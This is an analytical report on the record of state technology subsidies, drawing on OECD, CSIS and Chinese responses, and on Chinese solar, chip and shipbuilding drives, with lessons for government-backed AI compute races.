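# What the record of state technology subsidies predicts about AI compute races

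## What is a state subsidy drive, and what would count as success?

A state subsidy drive is a sustained effort by a government to build up one named industry with public money and rules. It is a concentrated form of industrial policy, which Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define as policy that explicitly targets a change in the structure of economic activity for some public goal. A government that chooses to promote one industry also passes over others, usually without announcing it. China has run the largest recent drives, but the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India have all put public money into semiconductors.

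The results of state technology subsidies have varied a great deal, even within one country. China built the world's largest solar and battery industries, but missed its own targets for chips over much the same years. *Wins and Losses*, a 2024 review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that Chinese chipmakers had plenty of state funding and still advanced far more slowly than the country's shipbuilders or electric-vehicle makers. Governments now subsidise the chips and data centres that provide AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A forecaster who takes solar panels as the precedent expects state money to bring a flood of cheap output, while one who takes chips expects slow, expensive progress some way behind the leaders. Which precedent fits AI compute depends partly on what the product is.

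An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Its core is one or more logic dies, small pieces of silicon that carry billions of transistors. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues describe how a factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, layer by layer, then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies. Transistor density depends on the process node, a manufacturing generation labelled by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The most advanced nodes rely on EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies and supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging step joins logic and memory into one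 unit. Different companies usually do these jobs. Nvidia, for example, designs AI chips but owns no chip factory, and it buys from manufacturers such as TSMC, which the Taiwanese government set up in 1987. A country that wants to make its own AI chips therefore needs several industries at once, and a shortage in any of them limits how many chips it can make.

In a compute race, each rival tries to have more AI computing power than the others, so a government that doubles its stock of AI chips loses ground if its rival triples its own. Relative position does not matter in this way for most subsidised products. A household with a cheap solar panel, for example, is no worse off when households abroad have cheaper ones.

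### The instruments

The simplest instrument is the grant, a cash payment to a firm, often tied to a factory or a research project. Tax breaks let a firm keep more of its profit, so they do little for an unprofitable firm. In China, firms with official high-technology status pay 15 per cent corporate income tax instead of the usual 25, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026).

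Below-market loans are harder to see because the subsidy need not appear in any government budget. A state bank lends at a lower rate than a commercial lender would charge the same borrower, and the difference is the subsidy. On a $1 billion loan, a rate three percentage points below market is worth $30 million a year to the borrower. Government guidance funds buy shares in companies. The state invests first and sets the priorities, professional managers choose the firms, and private investors are supposed to follow. China had more than 2,100 such funds by 2024. In practice, they have often tried to limit their risk as a cautious lender would. According to DiPippo and colleagues, more than half of the local funds had contracts that obliged start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed revenue or stock-listing targets.

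A government can also sell a favoured industry its inputs cheaply. Land sold to Chinese manufacturers was about two-thirds cheaper than land sold to other buyers within a kilometre, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate cited by DiPippo and colleagues. Several provinces, including Gansu and Guizhou, now cut electricity prices for data centres that run on domestic AI chips, to offset the extra power those chips need.

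The remaining instruments steer demand toward domestic products. Under procurement rules from 2025, Chinese public buyers give domestic goods a 20 per cent price advantage when they compare bids. A local-content rule reserves a subsidy or a sale for products with domestic parts, so that orders reach suppliers as well as the final manufacturer. India includes such incentives in its chip programme. Both kinds of rule shift much of the cost from the treasury to whoever must buy the more expensive or less proven product, and subsidy totals seldom include that cost.

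Countries subsidise firms in different ways. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has a database called MAGIC that tracks grants, tax concessions and below-market finance to 525 large industrial firms from 2005 to 2024 (OECD, 2026). Firms based in Japan, South Korea and the United States get most of their support through the tax system, while European firms get more of theirs as grants. Chinese firms rely on grants and especially on cheap loans. The OECD attributes these loans to a financial system in which state banks issue most corporate credit.

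### The arguments for and against

Economists' main argument for subsidy is that firms left to themselves will invest too little in learning to make things cheaply. A firm pays the whole cost of working out how, but rivals get part of the benefit by hiring its engineers or copying its methods. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect across seven generations of memory chips. A firm learned three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's, so firms still learned a good deal from their rivals' production.

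They also found that learning passed between firms in different countries as readily as between firms in the same one. A government seeking a national advantage therefore pays for some learning that benefits foreign firms. Goldberg and colleagues also found large cross-border spillovers, but they suspect that these come from deliberate dealings such as licensing, joint research and customers who carry know-how from one factory to another. Firms and governments can stop such dealings. The same study found no country outside the United States that had developed a domestic chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

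A second argument is about coordination. A maker of chip-manufacturing tools needs a factory willing to buy them, but the factory will not plan a production line around tools that don't exist yet. Each investment pays off only if the other goes ahead, so both companies may wait indefinitely. A government may not need large subsidies to solve this. Juhász and colleagues point out that it could bring the parties together, or offer guarantees that cost nothing if the investments succeed. Security is another argument, because a company that buys the cheapest foreign chip does not bear all of the country's losses if the supply stops.

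The usual objections are practical. Officials may not know which industries or technologies would repay support, and their mistakes do more harm when learning effects are strong. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) model two competing technologies and show that, when learning is strong, putting most of the money into either one can be better than splitting it more evenly. A government that follows this logic and backs the wrong technology has little invested in the right one.

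Recipients also have a strong incentive to lobby for the money, and to continue after the project has failed. DiPippo and colleagues describe a softer version in China, where firms gain access to resources by signaling alignment with the state's chosen sectors, sometimes at the expense of commercial performance.

Juhász and colleagues argue that a government need not pick winners consistently, provided that it can withdraw support from losers. They cite two loan guarantees from the US Department of Energy, one to Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that failed, and one that kept Tesla in business. The two look defensible as a portfolio, but the rule is hard to apply. Tesla was also in danger of failing, so an official who cut off every firm in trouble would have cut off Tesla. Cheap credit makes it even harder to withdraw support. In the OECD data, below-market loans tend to rise in crises and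 when firms need rescue, as with American carmakers in 2009 and Chinese heavy industry in 2015–16.

### The learning curve

Much of the optimism about subsidy drives rests on one empirical regularity, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noted in aircraft production in 1936:

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units producers have ever made, C1 is the cost of the first unit, C(Q) is the unit cost after Q units, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20 per cent, so a unit that cost $100 costs about $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Way and colleagues report that most measured rates lie between 5 and 40 per cent, while minerals and fossil fuels show almost no learning.

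A newcomer starts with higher costs because it has produced less. If costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, a producer with an eighth of the leader's cumulative output is three doublings behind, and its costs are nearly twice the leader's if it learns only from its own production. A subsidy can cover that gap while the newcomer accumulates output. Early doublings come quickly because the base is small.

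Small differences in the rate compound. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives solar panels a rate of about 20 per cent, an average over several studies. From 1976 to 2019, cumulative solar capacity doubled about 21 times and the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. That fall implies a rate of roughly 24 per cent (the article's footnote gives 19.3 per cent because of an error in the exponent). At 20 per cent, the price would have fallen only to about $1.

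The learning rate is more uncertain for chips. Irwin and Klenow estimated an average of 20 per cent for memory, and Goldberg and colleagues now put the rate for the chips they study at around 22 per cent. An earlier draft by the same team put it at 3.4 per cent, according to *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Ten doublings of cumulative output cut unit cost by 29 per cent at the lowest of these rates and by 92 per cent at the highest. The current version also finds much weaker learning when it leaves out what producers learn from abroad, which suggests that a country would learn more slowly if it lost contact with foreign firms.

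Rising output may accompany falling costs because output lowers costs, because lower costs raise sales, or because both simply follow the passage of time. When output grows exponentially, a curve based on time fits about as well as one based on cumulative production. The distinction matters because a subsidy can increase production, but this would not lower costs if they simply fall with time. Our World in Data's best evidence comes from military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the war, rather than low prices, determined orders. Prices fell faster as output surged and more slowly once the war ended, which supports a causal effect of production, at least for the goods in that study. Many products, including bicycles and fridges, do not follow the production curve.

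### Five tests of success

Most studies ask whether a policy moved some quantity, such as investment or exports. Juhász and colleagues call this effectiveness and separate it from success, which also requires that the policy fix a real market failure without too much damage elsewhere. Governments, for their part, often want several things at once. Five tests keep the different claims apart:

1. Output and market share. Does the industry produce at scale, and has it taken a larger part of the world market?
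2. The technical frontier. Are its best products as good as the best anywhere? In a compute race this target keeps moving.
3. Productivity and profit. Do its firms use labour and capital well, and could they live without support? Market share is a poor guide here. OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* finds that steelmakers with larger grants and cheaper loans tended to gain share even when their productivity was weaker.
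4. Benefit against cost. Do the gains exceed everything the public spent, including the hidden cost of cheap loans and land?
5. Security of supply. Could the country still obtain the product if foreigners refused to sell it? A costly, second-rate domestic chip may pass this test and fail the other four.

Each test needs an estimate of additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the subsidy. One study in the CSIS review attributes over half of the electric vehicles sold in China from 2015 to 2018 to central and local subsidies, which implies that a substantial minority would have sold anyway.

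Subsidies can do much better on one test than on another, as they did in Chinese shipbuilding. China made less than a tenth of the world's ships at the start of the century and more than half by 2023, so the industry clearly passed on market share. The economists Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Bin Zahur, whose work CSIS summarises, put the subsidies at 550 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013 and estimate that every 100 yuan brought Chinese builders only 18 yuan of additional lifetime profit. Most of the money went on attracting new firms, many of them inefficient, and the number of shipyards later fell by more than half.

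On those figures, the drive fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. But the 18 yuan excludes what shipping companies gained from cheaper vessels and any value the state places on having the yards. CSIS notes that Chinese officials may accept growth and market share in a priority sector instead of ordinary commercial returns.

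## How large are the subsidies, and how much of the outcome do they explain?

Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to report their subsidies every year, but 70 per cent of them reported nothing in 2025, according to the OECD. Researchers therefore have to estimate the totals, and their answers depend on where they look.

### Counting subsidies

One way to measure subsidies is to add up what governments announce. Goldberg and colleagues did this for chips, using an international database of trade-related policies. They found 58 chip policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022 and looked up the money attached to each. This method shows what governments are trying to do, even if nothing has come of it yet. India, for example, ranks fourth by value although it had no established chip industry. But announced money may take years to arrive, and the database covers only new policies.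 The team found no Taiwanese chip policy in those years, whereas the OECD, using company accounts, had earlier identified Taiwan as a major supporter of chip firms.

Announcements are an especially poor guide to subsidies in China, where the central government issues guidelines and the provinces design and pay for the programmes. Goldberg and colleagues could directly value only one Chinese policy, the Big Fund, a national chip investment fund launched in 2014, which they valued at $47 billion. For the provinces, they used a market-research firm's estimates published in the *Financial Times*. They warn that they do not know how the firm made these estimates or whether the estimates include some of the Big Fund's money.

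Another method, used in the OECD's MAGIC database, is to count what firms receive according to their accounts. This includes support from cities and counties that national budgets would not show. The database leaves out firms that failed or never grew large, and it depends on disclosure, which is getting worse in China. Many Chinese firms have replaced detailed lists of grants with a single line, and several big state aerospace companies no longer publish their accounts online.

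Companies don't report how much they save from below-market loans, so researchers have to estimate it. The OECD divides a firm's interest payments by its average debt to find the rate it pays. It then estimates the rate a private lender would have charged by taking a base rate and adding one margin for the firm's credit risk and another for any government guarantee. The result is sensitive to this benchmark. If a firm owes $1 billion at 3 per cent and its benchmark is 4.5 per cent, the estimated subsidy is $15 million a year. If the benchmark is half a point too high, the true figure is $10 million.

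MAGIC does not yet cover shares that governments buy on generous terms, nor does it cover cheap land or electricity. China uses all of these, and the OECD calls its estimate of the subsidy gap between Chinese and other firms conservative.

### What the OECD found

The OECD's MAGIC database, public since June 2026, covers 525 firms in 15 sectors. These firms received $108 billion in subsidies in 2024, or 1.3 per cent of their revenue. The share was higher only in 2009, when sales had collapsed. From 2005 to 2024, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much relative to revenue as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region.

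In 2024 subsidies averaged 3.1 per cent of revenue for Chinese firms, 1.2 per cent for North American ones and about 0.5 per cent for European ones, according to BOFIT's *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), a summary from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Subsidies to chipmakers worldwide averaged just over 2 per cent of revenue over two decades, but those to Chinese chipmakers reached nearly 10 per cent in 2021 and 2022. Solar panels were an exception in 2023 and 2024, when manufacturers in OECD countries received more relative to sales than their Chinese rivals, as Western governments tried to reduce their dependence on China.

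### From subsidies to market share

The OECD's most quoted result is that subsidies explain about 22 per cent of the market-share gains of firms that grew, and almost 60 per cent of the gains of Chinese firms. To estimate this, the OECD had to account for how governments choose which firms to support. A simple comparison counts growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the subsidy if governments back firms already outgrowing their rivals, and makes even helpful subsidies look harmful if they rescue failing firms.

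The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025), the econometric paper behind the figures, uses two main techniques. One reweights the sample so that firms with different levels of subsidy are similar in other measured respects. The other predicts a firm's subsidy from something outside the firm's control, such as the average subsidy in the rest of its sector. The paper estimates that an extra percentage point of subsidy relative to revenue adds between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to a firm's share of the world market. This is sizeable relative to the typical firm's yearly change in share, which is only about 0.12 points.

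The OECD then compares the gain this estimate predicts with the gain that occurred:

share explained = β × (firm's subsidy rate − sector average) ÷ actual change in market share

β is the estimated effect of one point of subsidy. If β is 0.1 and a firm's subsidy rate is three points above its sector's average, the predicted gain is 0.3 points. If the firm actually gained 0.5 points, subsidies explain 60 per cent of the gain. Individual firms vary too much for this ratio to be meaningful, so the OECD calculates it for groups. It gets 59 per cent for firms headquartered in China and 22 per cent for all firms whose share rose, whatever their country.

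The 59 per cent is much less certain than it looks, because it is proportional to β and the OECD's own estimates of β differ by a factor of three. If the published figure uses the highest estimate, switching to the lowest would reduce it to about 18 per cent. If it uses the lowest, switching to the highest would raise it above 100 per cent of the gain. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the Chinese group includes firms that lost share, while the other group contains only firms that gained it.

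Another problem is that cheap loans make up most of the Chinese total. When the OECD tested each type of subsidy separately, it found some evidence that grants and tax concessions affect market share but none for loans, although its steel study did find a link for loans within that industry. However, the calculation leaves out equity, land and protection from foreign competitors, so government policy as a whole may explain more than the measured subsidies do.

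The OECD measured each firm's share of all sales, including those at home, though some press coverage has presented the result as a claim about exports. In most sectors, Chinese firms gained mainly in their home market. Solar panels, ships and chips are among the exceptions. The paper also found no evidence that a given amount of subsidy does more for a Chinese firm than for any other. Chinese firms seem to have gained more partly because they received more subsidies.

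The OECD found that subsidies had no significant effect on recipients' profitability, and that their effect on productivity was either negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on the technique. It attributes these results to subsidised firms cutting prices and discouraging their rivals from investing. Tax concessions did better than other forms of support, with some positive effects on investment, productivity and profit.

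These results should be read with some caution. They mostly measure effects within the same year, but a chip factory may take several years to build and longer to run well, so the results are a weak test of the argument that firms learn by producing. The productivity measure also looks doubtful for some industries. It puts average productivity growth in solar panels below zero over a period when panels became much cheaper. For productivity and profit, the OECD's second technique assumes that subsidies to a firm's rivals affect the firm only through its own subsidy. That assumption fails if subsidised rivals hurt the firm directly by cutting their prices, as the OECD suspects they do.

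### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the report within days. Alice Li reports in *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’* that the ministry objected to the OECD's definition of a subsidy and complained that the report attributed Chinese gains solely to state support. The second complaint is wrong, because the report attributes 59 per cent of the gains to state support and leaves 41 per cent to other factors.

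Two economists at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank whose members come from government, finance and universities, wrote a more substantial reply. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (Zhu and Guo, 2026) uses annual reports from 2018 to 2025 for more than 5,300 non-financial companies listed in mainland China. It sorts the companies into a "new economy", which includes electric vehicles, batteries, solar and chips, and an "old economy" of mostly traditional industries.

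Government subsidies to the listed companies peaked at 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 175.8 billion in 2025, when they equalled only 0.3 per cent of revenue. About two-thirds went to the old economy. Borrowing was even more concentrated there. Construction, utilities and transport took on 51 per cent of the new debt, while five industries that represent the new economy, including electronics and machinery, took on 22 per cent despite having about 44 per cent of the firms. New-economy firms raised most of their outside money by selling shares.

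Zhu and Guo concede that some of these firms once relied heavily on the state. In 2018, subsidies to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, were more than three times its net profit and nearly 5 per cent of its revenue. By 2025 they had fallen to 22 per cent of profit and 2.3 per cent of revenue. At the carmaker BYD, subsidies fell from 58 per cent of profit to about 7 per cent, because profit grew ninefold while subsidies barely changed. Solar is the strongest evidence here against the view that grants keep unprofitable producers going. The 16 solar companies in the study lost 35.5 billion yuan in 2025, more than the year before, yet their subsidies fell from 6.7 billion yuan to 4.9 billion.

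The reply's main technical objection is to the OECD's interest-rate benchmark. For China, the OECD uses official base rates such as the Loan Prime Rate (LPR), a reference rate for bank lending, and adds margins for risk. Zhu and Guo point out that 48.8 per cent of loans in March 2026 were priced below the LPR and 41.9 per cent above it. The benchmark matters because the OECD estimates that Chinese firms received support worth 2.4 per cent of revenue over 2005–2024, and cheap loans account for 1.6 percentage points of that. Zhu and Guo argue that without the loans, Chinese firms got no more than firms elsewhere.

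They are right that the benchmark is probably too high. The OECD's method calls for a risk-free base rate, but a bank lending rate already includes some charge for risk, so using one as the base counts part of that risk twice. This doesn't show that the loans were fairly priced, because state banks dominate corporate lending and the going rate may itself be subsidised.

Even if the OECD has overstated the loan subsidy by a factor of two, Chinese firms received well above the North American average. Their total would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent of revenue, compared with the 0.9 per cent that the South China Morning Post reported for North American firms from the same data. With no loan subsidy at all, Chinese firms' support over the full period would be level with that of North American firms and still higher than that of European firms. In 2024, Chinese firms' grants and tax concessions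 came to 1.4 per cent of revenue, slightly more than all the support North American firms received.

The sample of 525 firms, 147 of them Chinese, is sensible for a study of world market share, so the number of firms is a weaker objection. The OECD chose the firms for their size, and in the version of the database behind its 2025 paper they made up at least two-thirds of world sales or capacity in their sectors. The small numbers in some sectors still make the estimates less precise.

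The point about older industries is true but does not contradict the OECD, whose five most subsidised sectors include steel, aluminium and shipbuilding. An industry's share of all subsidies is also a poor measure of how much it depends on them. In Zhu and Guo's own figures, subsidies are larger relative to profit in the new economy than in the old. They also used profitability to sort the firms, so it is not surprising that the new economy earned more and borrowed less.

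Zhu and Guo's figures for grants miss several important channels. The figures come from listed companies' accounts, so they leave out unlisted firms such as HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. The accounts also don't show the value of cheap land, and help given to buyers, such as a rebate on an electric car, can appear in them as ordinary sales. Most importantly for chips, Zhu and Guo treat share sales as evidence of market finance, but the Big Fund and other state funds support firms by buying their shares. The OECD doesn't count this support either, so both sides of the dispute leave out one of China's main ways of supporting its chip industry.

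Zhu and Guo make the strongest claim, that subsidies did not create these industries and that China could withdraw all of its subsidies with little effect. Their data start in 2018, when Chinese solar was already dominant, so we cannot use them to determine what created the industry. A subsidy that is large when a firm is weak and shrinks as it becomes profitable also fits what supporters of infant-industry policy recommend. The evidence does suggest that direct grants have become unimportant for the strongest firms, and this narrower claim is useful for forecasts.

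### Is China's chip support unusual?

In a paper last revised in February 2026, Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China is not an outlier in chip subsidies relative to the size of its economy. They estimate that over 2010–2022 China committed $42 to chip policies for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, and South Korea $51. This seems to conflict with the OECD's finding that Chinese chipmakers receive several times the usual rate of support.

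A country can spend a smaller share of its GDP on chip subsidies than another country does and still give its firms more support relative to their revenue. For example, a country with a GDP of $10 trillion that gives $10 billion to chip firms with sales of $100 billion would be spending 0.1 per cent of GDP, and the support would equal 10 per cent of the firms' revenue. A country with a GDP of $2 trillion that gives $4 billion to firms with sales of $200 billion would be spending 0.2 per cent of GDP, but the support would equal only 2 per cent of revenue. China resembles the first country because its economy is huge and its chip industry is still small by comparison.

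The studies also count different things. Goldberg and colleagues include the full value of a state loan or investment, since the government cannot spend that money elsewhere, whereas the OECD counts only the discount on a loan. The Korean figure depends almost entirely on one $72 billion package that the government announced in 2021. Without it, South Korea's total would be less than $4 per $1,000 of GDP.

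As a check, the same team inferred subsidies from prices. They used about 17,000 survey responses on wafer orders from 2004 to 2019 to estimate each country's production costs, then counted as a subsidy any cost advantage that wages, experience and product quality could not explain. China was not an outlier by this method either. But the unexplained advantage may have other causes, and the method does not capture support for research.

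In a compute race, the absolute amount probably matters more than either ratio, because the equipment for an advanced chip factory costs a small country as much as a large one. By Goldberg and colleagues' figures, China's commitments total about $500 billion, more than six times South Korea's. Most of that total comes from the provincial estimates they warn about.

### Did the money change what firms did?

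The most direct way to test additionality is to compare firms that a programme chose with similar firms that it did not. Li and Branstetter (2024) did this in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, which studies China's 2015 plan to move its manufacturers into advanced industries. They identified participants among 1,657 listed manufacturers by mentions of the plan in annual reports, then compared how participants and the other firms changed between 2011 and 2018. A stricter version counted firms as participants only if they also disclosed government money linked to the plan.

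Participants began to spend more on research relative to their sales, but there was no clear gain in their productivity or in their Chinese, US or European patents, according to *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. Participants were already larger, more productive and more active in research before the plan began, so comparing firms only after 2015 would have made these advantages look like effects of the plan.

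Firms in the plan received more money earmarked for innovation than the other firms did, but no more in total. The study therefore tests whether joining the plan and relabelling some of the money made a difference, and it cannot show how either group would have done without subsidies. It also ends three years after the launch, which is early for research to affect patents or productivity.

Other studies suggest that results depend on where the money goes. The OECD's literature review cites one study of Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007 in which support for competitive sectors raised productivity growth. In Britain, regional investment subsidies raised employment and investment, especially at small sites, but not productivity.

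Comparisons between firms also miss costs that fall on the rest of the economy. When a subsidy draws workers and capital into one firm, total output falls if other firms would have used them better. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that China's cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4 per cent of GDP a year. In the paper's model, subsidies push some industries to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold others back, and together these distortions lower China's overall productivity by about 1.2 per cent.

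That means the country produces roughly 1.2 per cent less than it could with the same workers and capital. The loss is smaller than the 4 per cent because much of a subsidy is a transfer from the treasury to a firm or its customers. The estimate excludes any value China places on a secure supply of chips. It is also an average across all industrial policy, so it cannot show whether support for a particular industry was worth the money.

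## How did solar subsidies create a dominant industry, and what did they waste?

Solar panels are the clearest case of a subsidy drive that ended in world dominance. China made less than 1 per cent of the world's panels in 2001. Two decades later it made more than 70 per cent, and 97 per cent of the silicon wafers inside them, according to Nahm's *Trailing the Market or Governing It?* (2023), a history of the industry by a political economist at Johns Hopkins University.

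### Foreign buyers and local money

The first large subsidies went to people who bought panels, mostly in Europe. In 2004 Germany improved its feed-in tariff, which guaranteed panel owners an above-market price for the electricity they sold to the grid. Spain and other countries also subsidised installations, and demand soon exceeded supply.

Chinese entrepreneurs built factories to serve these customers. Many had trained abroad, especially at the University of New South Wales in Australia. City governments helped with money, cheap land and tax breaks. Wuxi, for example, put $6 million into Suntech in return for a 75 per cent stake. Suntech opened its first plant there in 2001. The founder of LDK, who had made his fortune in protective gloves, opened a wafer factory in Xinyu in 2006.

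To make a solar panel, manufacturers cast polysilicon, a highly purified silicon, into ingots and slice them into thin wafers. They turn the wafers into cells, which generate the electricity, and wire the cells together behind glass. Chinese firms did not have to invent this process, because European and American toolmakers sold complete production lines with much of the know-how built into the machines. The German firm Centrotherm began selling these lines to Chinese customers in 2000. By 2007, Nahm reports, Chinese companies were mass-producing panels with cells at least as efficient as their competitors'.

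In that year they made 1,340 megawatts of panels, while China installed only 20. Spain alone provided half the revenue of Trina, one of the largest manufacturers, and almost two-thirds of its rival Yingli's. European governments and electricity customers therefore paid for much of the Chinese industry's early growth. China's share of world cell production rose from 14 per cent in 2006 to 60 per cent in 2013, while the market grew eighteen-fold, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), a report from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington.

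### Bust and rescue

After the 2008 financial crisis, Spain and other governments cut their support. Spain's share of Yingli's revenue fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent in a year. Chinese factories kept expanding anyway. Local officials' promotions depended partly on growth and jobs, and state banks kept lending, often with guarantees from local governments. Trina quadrupled its panel capacity between 2009 and 2012 without ever filling it. It broke the financial conditions of a loan in 2011 and again in 2012, and the banks waived them both times. Across the industry, factories used slightly less than half their capacity in 2011.

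Nahm found little public evidence that the loans carried interest rates far below the market. The banks helped mostly by being willing to lend at all and to overlook breaches.

By 2013 the United States and the European Union had both restricted imports of Chinese panels. Suntech declared bankruptcy that year, and LDK entered liquidation proceedings in 2014. The polysilicon business was even harsher. Jenny Chase, a BloombergNEF analyst quoted by Shi, says that hundreds of Chinese companies tried to make polysilicon between 2006 and 2012 and that the vast majority went bankrupt, though a few, such as Tongwei and Daqo, succeeded. Bankruptcy did not always eliminate a company's factories. Shunfeng, another Chinese solar company, bought Suntech's main manufacturing business in 2014.

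Beijing responded by creating customers at home. In 2012 it set a target of 21 gigawatts of installed solar capacity by 2015, and a year later raised the target to 35. A national feed-in tariff paid for the expansion, and China passed 43 gigawatts in 2015. The surcharge on electricity bills that funded the tariff never raised enough, and in 2022 the finance ministry had to find another $63 billion for overdue payments to wind and solar developers.

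From 2015 the government also reserved some installations for panels above a minimum efficiency and awarded those projects by auction. This gave manufacturers a reason to retire older products, but it did not stop local governments from backing new factories.

### Did Beijing lead?

Nahm argues that the central government mostly responded to what cities and firms had already done. The dates support this, since Beijing offered no national subsidy for installing panels until 2009, about a decade after the first manufacturers appeared. *Case studies of specific industries*, a review by Japan's economy ministry (METI), also describes solar as an export business that private entrepreneurs started. In 2007, Beijing planned for only 1.8 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. China had about 255 gigawatts by then, so a forecast based on the national plan would have been too low by a factor of more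 than 100.

Beijing also helped the solar industry grow, though it did not plan the industry or choose its winners. Its research programmes and high-technology zones helped draw scientists back to China. In 2010 it listed solar as a strategic industry, which encouraged state banks to lend to manufacturers that already had too few customers. The industry could hardly have grown so fast without those banks. Beijing also set the career incentives that made city officials compete for factories.

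### What did the subsidies cause?

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, try to separate the effect of the subsidies from growth that would have happened anyway. They searched a database of Chinese laws for city-level solar policies that provided money and found 78, in 43 of China's 358 cities, by 2020. They linked these policies to the patents, revenue and exports of 1,718 solar manufacturers. Policies that offered encouragement but no money had no effect on any outcome.

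Cities with promising solar firms may have been more likely to subsidise them, so the team compared each year's new subsidisers with a group of cities that never subsidised solar, weighted so that the group had followed a similar path before the subsidies began. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards. If patents rise from 10 to 25 in a subsidising city and from 10 to 15 in its comparison group, the estimated effect is 10 patents.

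On average, a subsidy raised solar firms' patents by 64 per cent, from about 13 a year in each city to 21.5, and the effect lasted at least 13 years. The results also held when patents were weighted by how often later ones cited them. The table gives the study's coefficients as approximate percentages for each type of subsidy.

| Subsidy | What it paid for | Patents | Number of solar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
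| Demand | Installing panels | +27% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) | +3% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Production | Making panels | +139% | +46% |
| Innovation and production together | Research as well as manufacturing | +189% | +51% |

Customers may still have been important despite the weak result for demand subsidies, because the method cannot detect a benefit that all the cities share. A city that pays for installations helps factories wherever they are, and German buyers helped factories in every Chinese city, including those in the comparison groups.

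In slides from July 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that when a city subsidised solar, patents in adjacent cities rose by roughly 45 per cent. This suggests that know-how spread faster than subsidised firms took customers from their neighbours. Had the subsidised cities grown by taking business from nearby cities, the country would have gained less than they did.

To estimate the national effect, the team built a model in which firms decide whether to enter the market, produce and innovate, and also learn from one another. In the model, city subsidies explain 45 per cent of the growth in innovation from 2006 to 2020. Modelled solar prices fall by half with subsidies and by a quarter without them, so subsidies explain half of the modelled decline. The actual decline was much larger, with panel prices falling by 91 per cent between 2004 and 2019.

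The most quoted result is that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that after counting lower carbon emissions. The $1.65 is extra revenue for energy manufacturers. If $1.50 of it paid for workers and materials that other industries would have used equally well, the real gain would be 15 cents, so the figure can't be compared with the 18 yuan of profit per 100 yuan of subsidy in shipbuilding. It also covers only city subsidies and ends in 2020, so it leaves out the cost of the national feed-in tariff and the industry's recent losses.

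In the model, a budget tilted heavily toward innovation returns $5.24 per dollar, compared with $1.69 for production subsidies alone and $1.04 for demand subsidies alone. But only ten cities had innovation subsidies, and all ten also subsidised production, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how knowledge spreads. Halving the assumed strength of these knowledge spillovers cuts the gain to electricity consumers from the innovation-heavy budget from 52 to 27 per cent. The evidence that production subsidies built up local industries is much stronger than the evidence for any of these ratios.

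### The present glut

Overcapacity persisted after the rescue of the 2010s. In 2022 the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's solar factories could make up to twice what buyers wanted. It expected capacity to exceed 1,100 gigawatts by the end of 2024, still more than double demand. Prices began to fall in late 2023, first for polysilicon and then along the rest of the supply chain.

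China's 22 main listed solar manufacturers lost a combined 31.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and 19 of them made a loss, according to *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), a report in the business outlet Yicai. Longi, one of the largest, has lost money for 12 quarters in a row. Tongwei and Daqo, the polysilicon makers that survived the earlier bust, lost 6.8 billion and 2.0 billion yuan. Companies elsewhere in the industry did better, and across 99 listed solar firms, including makers of equipment and the inverters that connect panels to the grid, profits almost cancelled out the losses.

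Polysilicon has the worst glut. According to 陆 (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, the industry's association expected plants to run at about 35 per cent of capacity in October, and unsold stocks at the end of that month equalled more than six months of demand. China's solar association counted more than 40 firms that went bankrupt, delisted or were sold between the start of 2024 and mid-2025.

Demand has weakened too. China installed 111 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, 54 per cent less than a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects a rush to connect projects before new electricity-pricing rules took effect in June 2025 (Slav, 2026, *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*). Beijing also cancelled an export tax rebate in April 2026, and July's solar exports were 21 per cent lower than a year earlier.

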